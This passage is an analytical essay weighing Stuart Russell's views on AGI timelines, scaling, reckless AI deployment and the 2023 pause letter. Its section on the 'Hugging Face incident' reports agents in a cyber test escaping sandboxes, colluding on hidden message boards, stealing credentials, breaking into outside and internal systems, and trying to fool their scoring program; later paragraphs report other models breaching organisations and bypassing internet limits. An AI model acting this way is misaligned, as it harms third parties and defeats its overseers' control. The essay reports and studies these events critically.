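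The answer also depends on what counts as scaling. If scaling means a larger network and more text, Russell's claim has held up well, because the biggest later gains also involved new training and new software. If it includes more computing power for reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, scaling explains much more of the progress. Russell's phrase, "data and computing power", could mean either.

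Russell's claim that AGI needs "several conceptual breakthroughs" looks weaker than it did. Fairly modest changes have brought a great deal of progress on one of them, planning over long periods, and the others might also need only modest changes.

### What other researchers expected

Many researchers shared Russell's doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

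The survey asked about scaling up current AI approaches in general, not only LLMs. TechSpot described it more narrowly, as a question about adding computing power and data to current models. About two-thirds of respondents were mainly academics and 19 per cent worked in corporate research, so the companies doing most of the scaling had little representation. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on.

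In a separate question, 61.8 per cent of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Symbolic methods work with explicit statements and rules, as a logic program does.

Russell was on the panel behind the report and co-chaired its chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer. The survey is good evidence that he wasn't an outlier in early 2025. But the respondents answered before the results of 2026, so the majority opinion is weak evidence of what the technology can't do now.

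### Has Russell changed his mind?

Russell has changed his mind about when AGI will arrive. In July 2023 he gave no date and said it was very difficult to predict when researchers would find the missing pieces. He reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had previously estimated 30 to 50 years or more but now estimated 5 to 20. Every AI researcher Russell had spoken to in the previous year felt that AGI was much closer than people had thought.

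That December, Russell (2023) repeated the puzzle claim to a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, but left out LIGO, the three breakthroughs and his doubt about scaling. The omissions may mean little, since the statement was much shorter than his July testimony and referred readers to it. He also wrote that people's intuitions about LLMs are untrustworthy, and that some consider LLMs the first general-purpose AI because language is general-purpose.

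By late 2026 he did give a timeline, saying at the Hindustan Times summit that the world was one to four years from AGI, according to Mint. Mint paraphrased him and may have left out some of his qualifications. He cited the mathematics results as examples and thought AI's abilities could extend to physics, chemistry, cosmology and drug discovery.

Russell doesn't appear to have withdrawn his claim that scaling LLMs isn't enough. In his interview with ERR Novaator, he agreed that LLMs are the current craze and compared them to expert systems, the rule-based programs that were fashionable in the mid-1980s. Some researchers kept working on neural networks through that boom, and without their work there would be no LLMs today. He said there are arguments that older AI technology may turn out to be the right direction.

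Russell starts from the fact that a neural network is a kind of circuit. Before general-purpose computers existed, people wired circuits to do particular calculations. Once they had computers and programming languages, they wrote programs instead. He finds it odd that AI researchers have gone back to circuits, which they use because training works by small improvements and a small change to a program usually breaks it. He would like researchers to look for programming languages in which code can change gradually and keep getting better. Instead, he said, they found something that more or less works and are rushing after that one idea.

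Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and ran its own programs to do long sums. An LLM that does this already combines the two approaches to some extent, without the new languages Russell wants.

Russell's forecast and his criticism of LLMs are compatible, because an approach can be the wrong direction in the long run, or dangerous, and still reach AGI first. But a forecast of one to four years suggests he thinks researchers have found the missing pieces or soon will, and he hasn't said what they are. His main evidence that AGI is close also comes from the companies whose approach he criticises.

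### Why his doubts did not reassure him

In 2023, right after listing the missing breakthroughs, Russell told the senators a story about nuclear physics. At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, someone asked Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, whether people might unlock the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years. Rutherford said that anyone who looked to the atom for power was "talking moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech in the *Times*, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction.

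Russell concluded that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when so much money and talent is going into the problem. By Hogarth's count, eight organisations had raised $20 billion to develop AGI in the first three months of 2023, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation for the same period. A list of missing breakthroughs is a poor guide to how long they will stay missing, because one person may supply a missing idea overnight.

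The story of Rutherford's mistake is a single, carefully chosen case, so it doesn't show that a sudden breakthrough is likely. Experts have also promised breakthroughs that didn't come. According to the AAAI chapter that Russell co-chaired, AI went through several "winters" because researchers had promised too much.

Russell's argument for preparing now depends only on a reasonable chance that AGI will arrive soon, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. If AGI comes late, people will have done the work early and have time to spare, but if it comes before they are ready, he thinks they may not get another chance.

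The story also applies to Russell himself. He had just said that there wasn't even the beginning of an idea of how LLMs could match LIGO, and Rutherford had made the same kind of statement about the atom.

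## Why does he call the release of these systems reckless?

In October 2023 Russell told the Guardian that increasing AI systems' capabilities "before we understand how to make them safe is utterly reckless", Common Dreams reported. He was talking about building more powerful systems, not about selling existing ones.

He had criticised their release that spring, a few weeks after he signed the pause letter. He told the World Economic Forum that nobody understood how GPT-4 worked, yet companies were "just releasing these systems onto hundreds of millions of unsuspecting people". Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* reports in paraphrase that he considered deployment a recipe for disaster. Bove (2026) likewise summarised his view in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, writing that Big Tech is "recklessly gambling".

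Evidence for one charge may not support the other. If a chatbot slanders somebody, the harm comes from releasing it, but an experimental model that breaks into another company's computers does harm because it was built and tested, even if nobody ever sells it.

### The argument about release

Russell argues that developers can't show LLMs are safe, or reliably stop them from misbehaving, because nobody understands them. Other industries don't accept this as an excuse. A nuclear operator who said it was pretty difficult to stop a plant exploding would not be allowed to run the plant. People trust aeroplanes enough to board them, he said, because governments heavily regulate aircraft design and pilot training.

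He also thinks the law should act before anyone gets hurt. Police fine drivers for speeding without waiting for them to kill someone. In the same way, he would fine a company whose chatbot gives the public medical advice that an unlicensed person couldn't legally give.

Companies might reply that they can't afford to have people supervise so many conversations. Russell said this argument doesn't "really fly" when a company earns revenue from hundreds of millions of users, but it is stronger than he allowed. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and one person can check 200, checking them all would take 500,000 people. Checking only those about serious medical questions, if they were 2 per cent of the total, would take 10,000 people, which a large company could afford. His demand is reasonable for a few dangerous subjects but not for everything a chatbot writes.

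### Saying "bad dog"

Russell compares reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to saying "bad dog" whenever a model misbehaves and hoping it learns. He told the World Economic Forum that OpenAI had proudly announced that its latest model misbehaved 29 per cent less often than the previous one, "but it still misbehaves".

A 29 per cent fall in misbehaviour per conversation is worth having, but total misbehaviour still rises if use grows by more than about 41 per cent (1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.41). ChatGPT's use was growing quickly at the time, so a safer model could easily have done more harm overall.

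His more basic objection is that an LLM learns to write what is plausible rather than what is beneficial. When a user asked ChatGPT for documented cases of sexual harassment at universities, it invented an incident, named a real person as the culprit and cited newspaper articles that didn't exist. A made-up citation is plausible because real articles are full of citations. Russell concluded that developers can't easily fix this by repeatedly telling the model "bad dog".

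This describes next-word prediction well, but RLHF less well. People rank answers partly for accuracy, so the training does push the model towards something other than plausibility, but they can also reward an answer that only looks accurate.

The criticism applies most strongly to open-weight models. In December 2023 Russell told a Senate forum that it was "trivially easy" to remove the guardrails from a model that anyone can download. A company can correct a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

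Russell said that when companies responded to such complaints at all, they mostly recommended teaching users to avoid prompts that cause offensive output, which he called blaming the victim.

### What worried him in 2023

In 2023 Russell was more worried about people misusing GPT-4 than about it going rogue. He told the World Economic Forum that such misuse was "very feasible".

His example was political persuasion. Someone could have a model read everything a person has posted online and write an article to make that person less supportive of Ukraine. The model could do this for a million people in a morning. If the articles worked on 10 per cent of them, the campaign could reach 50 million people that afternoon. In his December statement he cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States cost about $20 million and would now cost about $1,000.

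In his July testimony, Russell also described an exercise at MIT in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students within an hour and advised them on how to obtain the pathogens.

These examples show that harmful material had become cheap and easy to get, but not how much harm would follow. The 10 per cent success rate was hypothetical, and sending an article to a million people is much easier than changing their minds. Someone who got advice on a pathogen would still have the much harder task of making it. Still, a company that releases a product to the public should think about what its worst customers will do with it, and Russell had reason to doubt that RLHF would stop them.

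### Checking the nuclear comparison

By 2026 Russell was talking much more about extinction. In New Delhi that February, according to Mint, he said European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. He said AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and engineers at leading companies had told him 60 or 70 per cent. "So we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million," he said.

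That result doesn't follow from the numbers. Ten per cent is 1 million times as large as one in 10 million, and 70 per cent is 7 million times as large.

Russell also made the comparison in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), where he argued that if a one in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

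| Occasion | Acceptable risk per year | Estimated risk from AI | Factor he gave | Factor by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, December 2025 | Extinction: 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10 to 25% (from executives quoted in the article) | 100,000 to 1 million | 10 million to 250 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nuclear failure: 1 in 10 million | 10 to 70% | 10 million to 50 million | 1 million to 7 million |
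| Munich conference | Extinction: 1 in 100 million | About 10% | 10 million | 10 million |

In New Delhi he was probably using the stricter limit for extinction without saying so. Risks of 10 to 50 per cent are exactly 10 to 50 million times a limit of one in 100 million. The factors he gave in December 2025 are too low for the executives' estimates and fit a risk of one in 1,000 instead.

There is also a problem with the units. The nuclear limit is a risk per year, while the executives' figures are for extinction happening at all. If the total probability is p and the danger is spread evenly over n years, the yearly risk is

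1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 per cent chance is about 1 per cent a year, and a 70 per cent chance is about 11 per cent a year. Compared with one in 10 million, these are about 100,000 and 1.1 million times too high. But the danger might not be spread evenly, and most of it could come in the year that someone first builds a machine more capable than people.

The nuclear limit also applies to one plant, whereas the AI estimates cover a whole industry. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors had a one-in-10-million chance of failure, the chance that at least one failed in a given year would be about one in 25,000. That brings the factor down to between about 260 and 2,800. But a meltdown doesn't kill everyone on Earth, so the limit for extinction should be far stricter.

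Depending on such choices, the factor ranges from hundreds to hundreds of millions, so Russell shouldn't present it as a measurement. But if the insiders' estimates are even roughly right, the risk is far above an acceptable level under any of these choices.

### What are the insiders' estimates worth?

Insiders' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are weak evidence because they are guesses, with no past cases to check them against. Insiders also talk to each other, so ten people who say 20 per cent may not have reached that figure independently. Russell's figure of 60 or 70 per cent comes from engineers he doesn't name, and people with extreme fears may be more likely to confide in him.

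Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology rather than a measured figure like an aircraft's failure rate.

Recklessness, though, depends on what people believe about the risk as well as on the true risk. A driver who thinks his brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and drives through a crowd anyway, is reckless even if the brakes work. If executives mean what they say, their estimates are better evidence that they believe they are taking an enormous risk than that the risk really is enormous.

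Executives who believe that a less careful competitor will build the same technology anyway may reasonably think that stopping would make things worse. Russell partly accepts this defence. In an interview reported by NDTV, he said he believed the chief executives of the main AI companies want to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally". At a separate NDTV event, he said that some say privately, "I wish I could stop". He therefore puts much of the blame on governments, whose failure to intervene he called "a total dereliction of duty".

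### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a weakness that the agent has to exploit to get a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

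- 12 May: During a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages, asking for a missing file.
- Late May: An agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access.
- 4 to 8 July: The agents' activity made the package store crash. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing. Agents soon set up a new message board.
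- 9 July: An agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform.
- 10 July: An agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- 11 and 12 July: Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took more credentials and obtained some private data.
- 13 to 19 July: Agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.
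- 19 and 20 July: A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

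Many agents had started with a task they couldn't do. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out any flag without doing the task. They expected the scoring program to check how they had got each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it and attacked Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

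The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised what they were doing. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued because it might lead to a solution. A second hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused, and one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." But Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

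The agents showed little sign of malice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many tried to fool the scoring program. A machine that does damage because it pursues a badly chosen measure of success is close to what Russell had warned about for years.

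### Was OpenAI reckless?

OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. Such a test is sensible, as crash-testing cars is, but it must be run somewhere that can contain the damage.

OpenAI had two kinds of protection that it didn't use. One was ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, which in later tests reduced the models' tendency to compromise computer systems, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The other was a set of programs that monitor models' chains of thought. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

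That second claim may be too generous, because OpenAI used what it had learned about the incident to improve its monitoring for the investigation. But if the claim is even roughly right, the company could have prevented the attack with a precaution it already had.

OpenAI also missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who handled the crash in early July didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in late May. This looks more like negligence than recklessness, since there is no evidence that managers understood the danger and decided to accept it. But it supports Russell's complaint to the World Economic Forum that the AI industry lacks the "culture of safety" found in nuclear power.

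OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of its systems during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

In Russell's comparison, the trainer was giving the dog treats for bad behaviour. But the training was reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks, not RLHF, so it doesn't show that human feedback made the models worse.

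Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. The three outside investigators spent a total of six days at the company and looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the training incidents, the quality of its safeguards and its plans to fix them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they say any important removals are noted in it. METR has since called for independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder.

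### Failures in testing and harm after release

Anthropic had similar failures. Three of its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

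On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the company's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

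In these cases, companies were testing or training the models, not selling them to the public. The cases are therefore good evidence for Russell's statement that increasing capabilities before understanding safety is reckless, but poor evidence that releasing chatbots is reckless. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a rule requiring developers to prove a product safe before selling it would not have prevented the attack.

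Harm to users is better evidence of whether the release was reckless. The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says* reported that Russell pointed to "AI psychosis" at a conference in Paris in February 2026. The term describes cases in which conversations with a chatbot encourage someone to act irrationally or to harm themselves. The invented harassment case is another example.

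Such cases can be very serious, but they don't show how often release causes harm. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would have a mental health crisis in any given year even without a chatbot. To find out how many of these crises chatbots cause, researchers would have to compare users with similar non-users, or study what happens when a company changes its model. Russell can argue without this evidence that companies should have checked before release, but he would need it to say how much damage their failure to check has done.

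### His evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Russell testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded and accused of betraying its promise to remain a nonprofit. Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWEEK's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

OpenAI had tried to keep Russell out of court, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI as Russell. That makes it hard for OpenAI to dismiss concern about extinction as eccentric, although signing it didn't commit Altman to Russell's estimates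 or to his view of how companies behave.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI* reports that, at OpenAI's request, she stopped Russell from discussing threats to human existence.

According to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), Russell told the jury about less extreme dangers, including discrimination, job losses, misinformation and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. He also said the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" race was itself a threat to humanity.

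His testimony gives little support to the charge of recklessness. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that he wasn't assessing the company's structure or its safety policies. He had explained why competition might make companies careless, but not whether OpenAI had been careless. Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour, which is a reason for some caution about the testimony, though he had been making the same argument publicly for years.

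### What developers and sceptics reply

Russell told the World Economic Forum that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused people like him the day before of being "prophets of doom". Russell replied, "We're not predicting doom. We're saying we need to work on containment." The reply was fair in 2023, when he also said he wasn't too concerned about GPT-4. It is less convincing beside some of his later remarks, such as his statement in New Delhi that AI's creators were telling governments their technology would "kill every single person on Earth with a 25% probability". He was describing other people's estimates, but he repeated the most alarming ones without explaining how weak they are.

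Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who was on the New Delhi panel with Russell, told Mint that she didn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". She still wanted more work on finding weaknesses and reducing risks, so Russell's case for caution doesn't depend on his most frightening figures.

The developers' main reply is that they take safety seriously. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed information on capabilities, testing and possible risks with each new model. These reports, often called system cards, are evidence that the companies do look for danger. For example, OpenAI admitted that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

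But a developer can report a danger without showing that it is acceptably small. A drug company that publishes its trial results still needs a regulator's approval, whereas an AI developer largely decides for itself whether its results are good enough. In Paris, Russell asked his audience to imagine that AI systems were failing safety tests and behaving dangerously. "I'm sure we would respond," he said, implying that this was already happening and that the response was inadequate.

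Delaying the release of these systems can also do harm. Russell told the World Economic Forum that many people have trouble getting good medical advice because they can't afford it or their country has too few services. He suggested that a chatbot could make an initial assessment and pass serious cases to a licensed person. For people who would otherwise get no advice at all, keeping a fairly reliable chatbot off the market could lead to deaths.

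Russell answers the general argument about benefits by pointing to Chernobyl. He said the number of new nuclear plants commissioned each year fell by a factor of about ten after the disaster, so a badly run industry can lose its benefits as well as cause harm. A critic could argue from the same history that fear of a rare disaster can leave people with a more familiar harm, such as pollution from coal. Russell himself says that as a child he liked nuclear power because it would replace the coal stations that polluted the cities.

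Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people and organisations learned to use them. They expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, and they think much of the safety work has to happen where people use it. For example, an email written by a model may be harmless or part of a fraud, and the model often lacks the context to distinguish the two. On this view, releasing a model isn't reckless in itself, because society has time to adapt and can build defences where problems appear.

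Russell had answered part of this argument in 2023, when a World Economic Forum interviewer asked whether governments should regulate uses rather than models. He had "some sympathy" with the idea, because nobody holds a calculator's manufacturer responsible if someone uses it to work out a lethal dose. But a calculator only outputs a number, he argued, while a chatbot can produce a racist insult or a false accusation by itself.

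The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain on the normal-technology view, because nobody was using the agents to commit a crime. But OpenAI responded with fairly ordinary engineering. It built stronger barriers between machines, required monitoring, and told staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If these measures work, Narayanan and Kapoor can count the attack as the kind of accident that industries learn from.

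Russell doubts that safety fixes will keep working as models become more capable, and some former insiders agree. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, a former OpenAI researcher warned that they may be "duct tape that will fall off later" (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell the council how big the risk is.

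## Why did he sign the pause letter, and does he still want a pause?

If developers can't say how big the risk is, they could stop building more powerful systems until they can. In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for such a pause. On 29 March Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565.

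Russell also helped shape the letter. The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote it after consulting experts such as him and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers didn't act quickly.

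During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit and oversee them. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

The signatories didn't ask anyone to stop AI research in general. Companies could keep selling GPT-4 and everything else already on the market, and researchers would focus on making existing systems safer and easier to understand.

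It wasn't clear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute later suggested a limit on the computing power used in a training run. A developer might have overtaken GPT-4 while staying under that limit, because the reasoning models that came later owe much of their ability to a new kind of training rather than a larger network.

Besides a six-month pause, the letter called for powerful systems to be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Nobody knew how to establish that for a language model, and the institute admitted that the new rules and regulators would take longer than six months to put in place. Any signatory who took the standard seriously was therefore asking for a much longer pause.

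### How Russell explained it

Russell told the World Economic Forum that some people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. He signed because the technology was moving fast and governments were slow, so regulation needed time to catch up. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), he argued in the Guardian on 2 April that governments must step in if big technology companies refuse to see the risks.

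He told the World Economic Forum that the pause covered the "development and release" of more powerful models. In an April 2023 radio interview, Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities*, he spoke mainly about release. He said the signatories were simply asking developers to take sensible precautions before deploying a system that would affect millions or even billions of people.

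The letter's main demand was a pause on training, so a company could still have released a powerful model it had already finished. A ban on release alone would have let companies keep building stronger models in private, where accidents can also happen, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face later showed.

His main example in the radio interview was a man in Belgium who had reportedly killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him. The case illustrates Russell's point that developers can't guarantee how these systems will behave. But the pause wouldn't have affected a chatbot that was already in use, so the case is a better argument for checking existing products than for the pause.

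He also exaggerated how much official support the letter had. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has adopted the principle that AI systems should be robust and shouldn't pose an undue risk. Russell said that all the major governments had therefore "arguably" already supported the petition. But a government can endorse safe AI without supporting a moratorium, and China isn't a member of the OECD.

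### Could anyone have enforced it?

Some critics told Russell that regulation was impossible and the letter was a waste of time. He replied that governments had regulated many other technologies, and that some of those industries wouldn't exist without regulation. His closest precedent was genetic engineering. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restrict experiments on disease organisms. Bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to the human genome came later, and Russell said they had mostly held.

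Paul Berg, one of the organisers of Asilomar, wrote in 2008 that it is too late to regulate a new technology once commercial interests dominate the conversation. Russell quoted this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to doubt that the pause could work, because companies were already competing to sell language models by March 2023. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to.

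Russell's more practical answer was to work through the few companies that make AI chips. He told Science Friday that hardware manufacturers had already cooperated worldwide on copy protection, and that they might build chips that run only programs with a safety certificate. He still held this view in November 2026, when he told ERR Novaator that manufacturers should build an unremovable lock into chips.

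People often get round copy protection, so it isn't an encouraging example, and a single dangerous AI system might do far more damage than a few pirated films. New chips also couldn't have enforced a pause in 2023, because developers already had enough old ones.

Other researchers have since described a more detailed plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (October 2026). Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train advanced models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Old chips would gradually go out of use. A government could enforce this because the supply chain has bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

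The researchers admit that it may be impossible to detect a small model being trained on one computer. But they say training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. This answers the claim that a pause is technically impossible, but a pause would still require the United States and China to agree.

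### "But China"

Russell complained to the World Economic Forum that people say "but China" as if it settles every argument. He thought it illogical to do something bad because China might do it too. His argument is convincing if an uncontrolled system would threaten everyone, because then nobody gains by building it first. It won't persuade a government that thinks the risk is small and the military advantage large.

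The Future of Life Institute's answer was that six months wasn't long enough for other countries to catch up. Whether that's true depends on the size of the US lead. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that leading US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals. If only US companies paused for six months, they would lose half or all of a lead that size. The signatories avoided this problem in theory by requiring every key developer to take part.

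Russell also said that China announced very strict rules after the letter came out. The rules required AI systems to produce true information, which language models can't guarantee, and he said many people saw this as a de facto ban. The rules didn't stop Chinese companies from producing models such as DeepSeek R1, and by November 2026 Russell was describing a system of licences and compulsory government tests, Mint reported.

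He still argues that China is stricter than the United States. That may be true of products, but a licence to offer a chatbot to the public doesn't in itself limit how powerful a model a company may train.

In September 2026 he told NDTV that an AI agreement could be compared to the ban on CFCs, the refrigeration gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Countries jointly banned them because the damage threatened everyone. He thinks losing control of an AI system would too, so the United States and China have a shared interest in minimum standards. An AI agreement would be harder to reach because AI, unlike refrigerants, offers a military advantage.

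### Hype and present harms

Other critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do, and its wording gave them some reason to think so. The signatories warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Russell told the World Economic Forum that companies had in effect added hundreds of millions or billions of "human-sized intellects" to the world, but said in the same interview that the systems didn't seem to be AGI.

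In 2026 he answered a related charge, that people in the industry talk about extinction to raise the value of their shares. He told NDTV that Sam Altman had warned of the danger in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no tech companies, the computer scientist Alan Turing had expected machines to take control. Turing is the better example, because Altman co-founded OpenAI later in 2015. But neither example refutes the original complaint, because even a sincere warning can make a product sound more impressive than it is.

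Researchers including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell argued that the letter ignored the misuse of AI today and focused on hypothetical future threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. All three had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the first work the letter cited as evidence of AI's risks.

The Future of Life Institute replied that it also cared about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and that people could work on both. Russell told Science Friday that he was talking about real risks from current systems and "not the sort of apocalyptic risks of taking over the world".

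His explanation is a better answer to the critics than the letter is. Some of the letter's proposals to governments, such as liability and watermarks on AI-generated material, would help with existing harms. But the signatories wanted developers to stop only the training of future systems, so the critics were right about the letter's central demand.

### What happened after the letter

Developers did not agree to a general pause. When the World Economic Forum's interviewer pointed this out a few weeks later, Russell said that was "up for debate". He cited China's rules and said Altman had essentially agreed with the letter and had promised not to train GPT-5.

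This was too hopeful. Altman hadn't signed the letter, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company may well have gone six months without training GPT-5, but it could have done so without changing its plans, and outsiders couldn't check. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause for this reason.

Regulation didn't catch up either. In 2023, US Senate leader Charles Schumer's plan for strict AI rules had encouraged Russell. In November 2026, according to Mint, Russell said the United States had only "a few state-specific disclosure requirements". More than three and a half years had passed, about seven times the length of the proposed six-month pause, so the pause alone would probably have achieved little. The institute mainly hoped that a pause would create the political will for longer-term measures, and nobody can now test whether it would have.

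Amodei didn't sign in 2023 either. He later explained that the models of the time couldn't act as agents "in any coherent way" and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Russell largely agreed, telling Science Friday that, as far as anyone knew, those models posed no risk of taking control. But they disagreed about when to act. Russell wanted safeguards in place before dangerous systems existed, while Amodei called for slower progress after OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company.

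### The statements he signed later

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 didn't call for a pause or any other specific measure, which may be why Altman could sign it too.

The statement of 22 October 2025, which Russell signed, went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The statement uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, later reported almost 65,000 signatures.

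When the statement came out, the Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* quoted Russell's comment that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the same text an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

The second description is closer to the text. A prohibition with conditions for lifting it is still a prohibition until those conditions are met, and nobody can say how long that would take. Russell's comment also leaves out the condition about public support. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would remain. He is right, though, that the statement would not restrict existing chatbots or most AI research.

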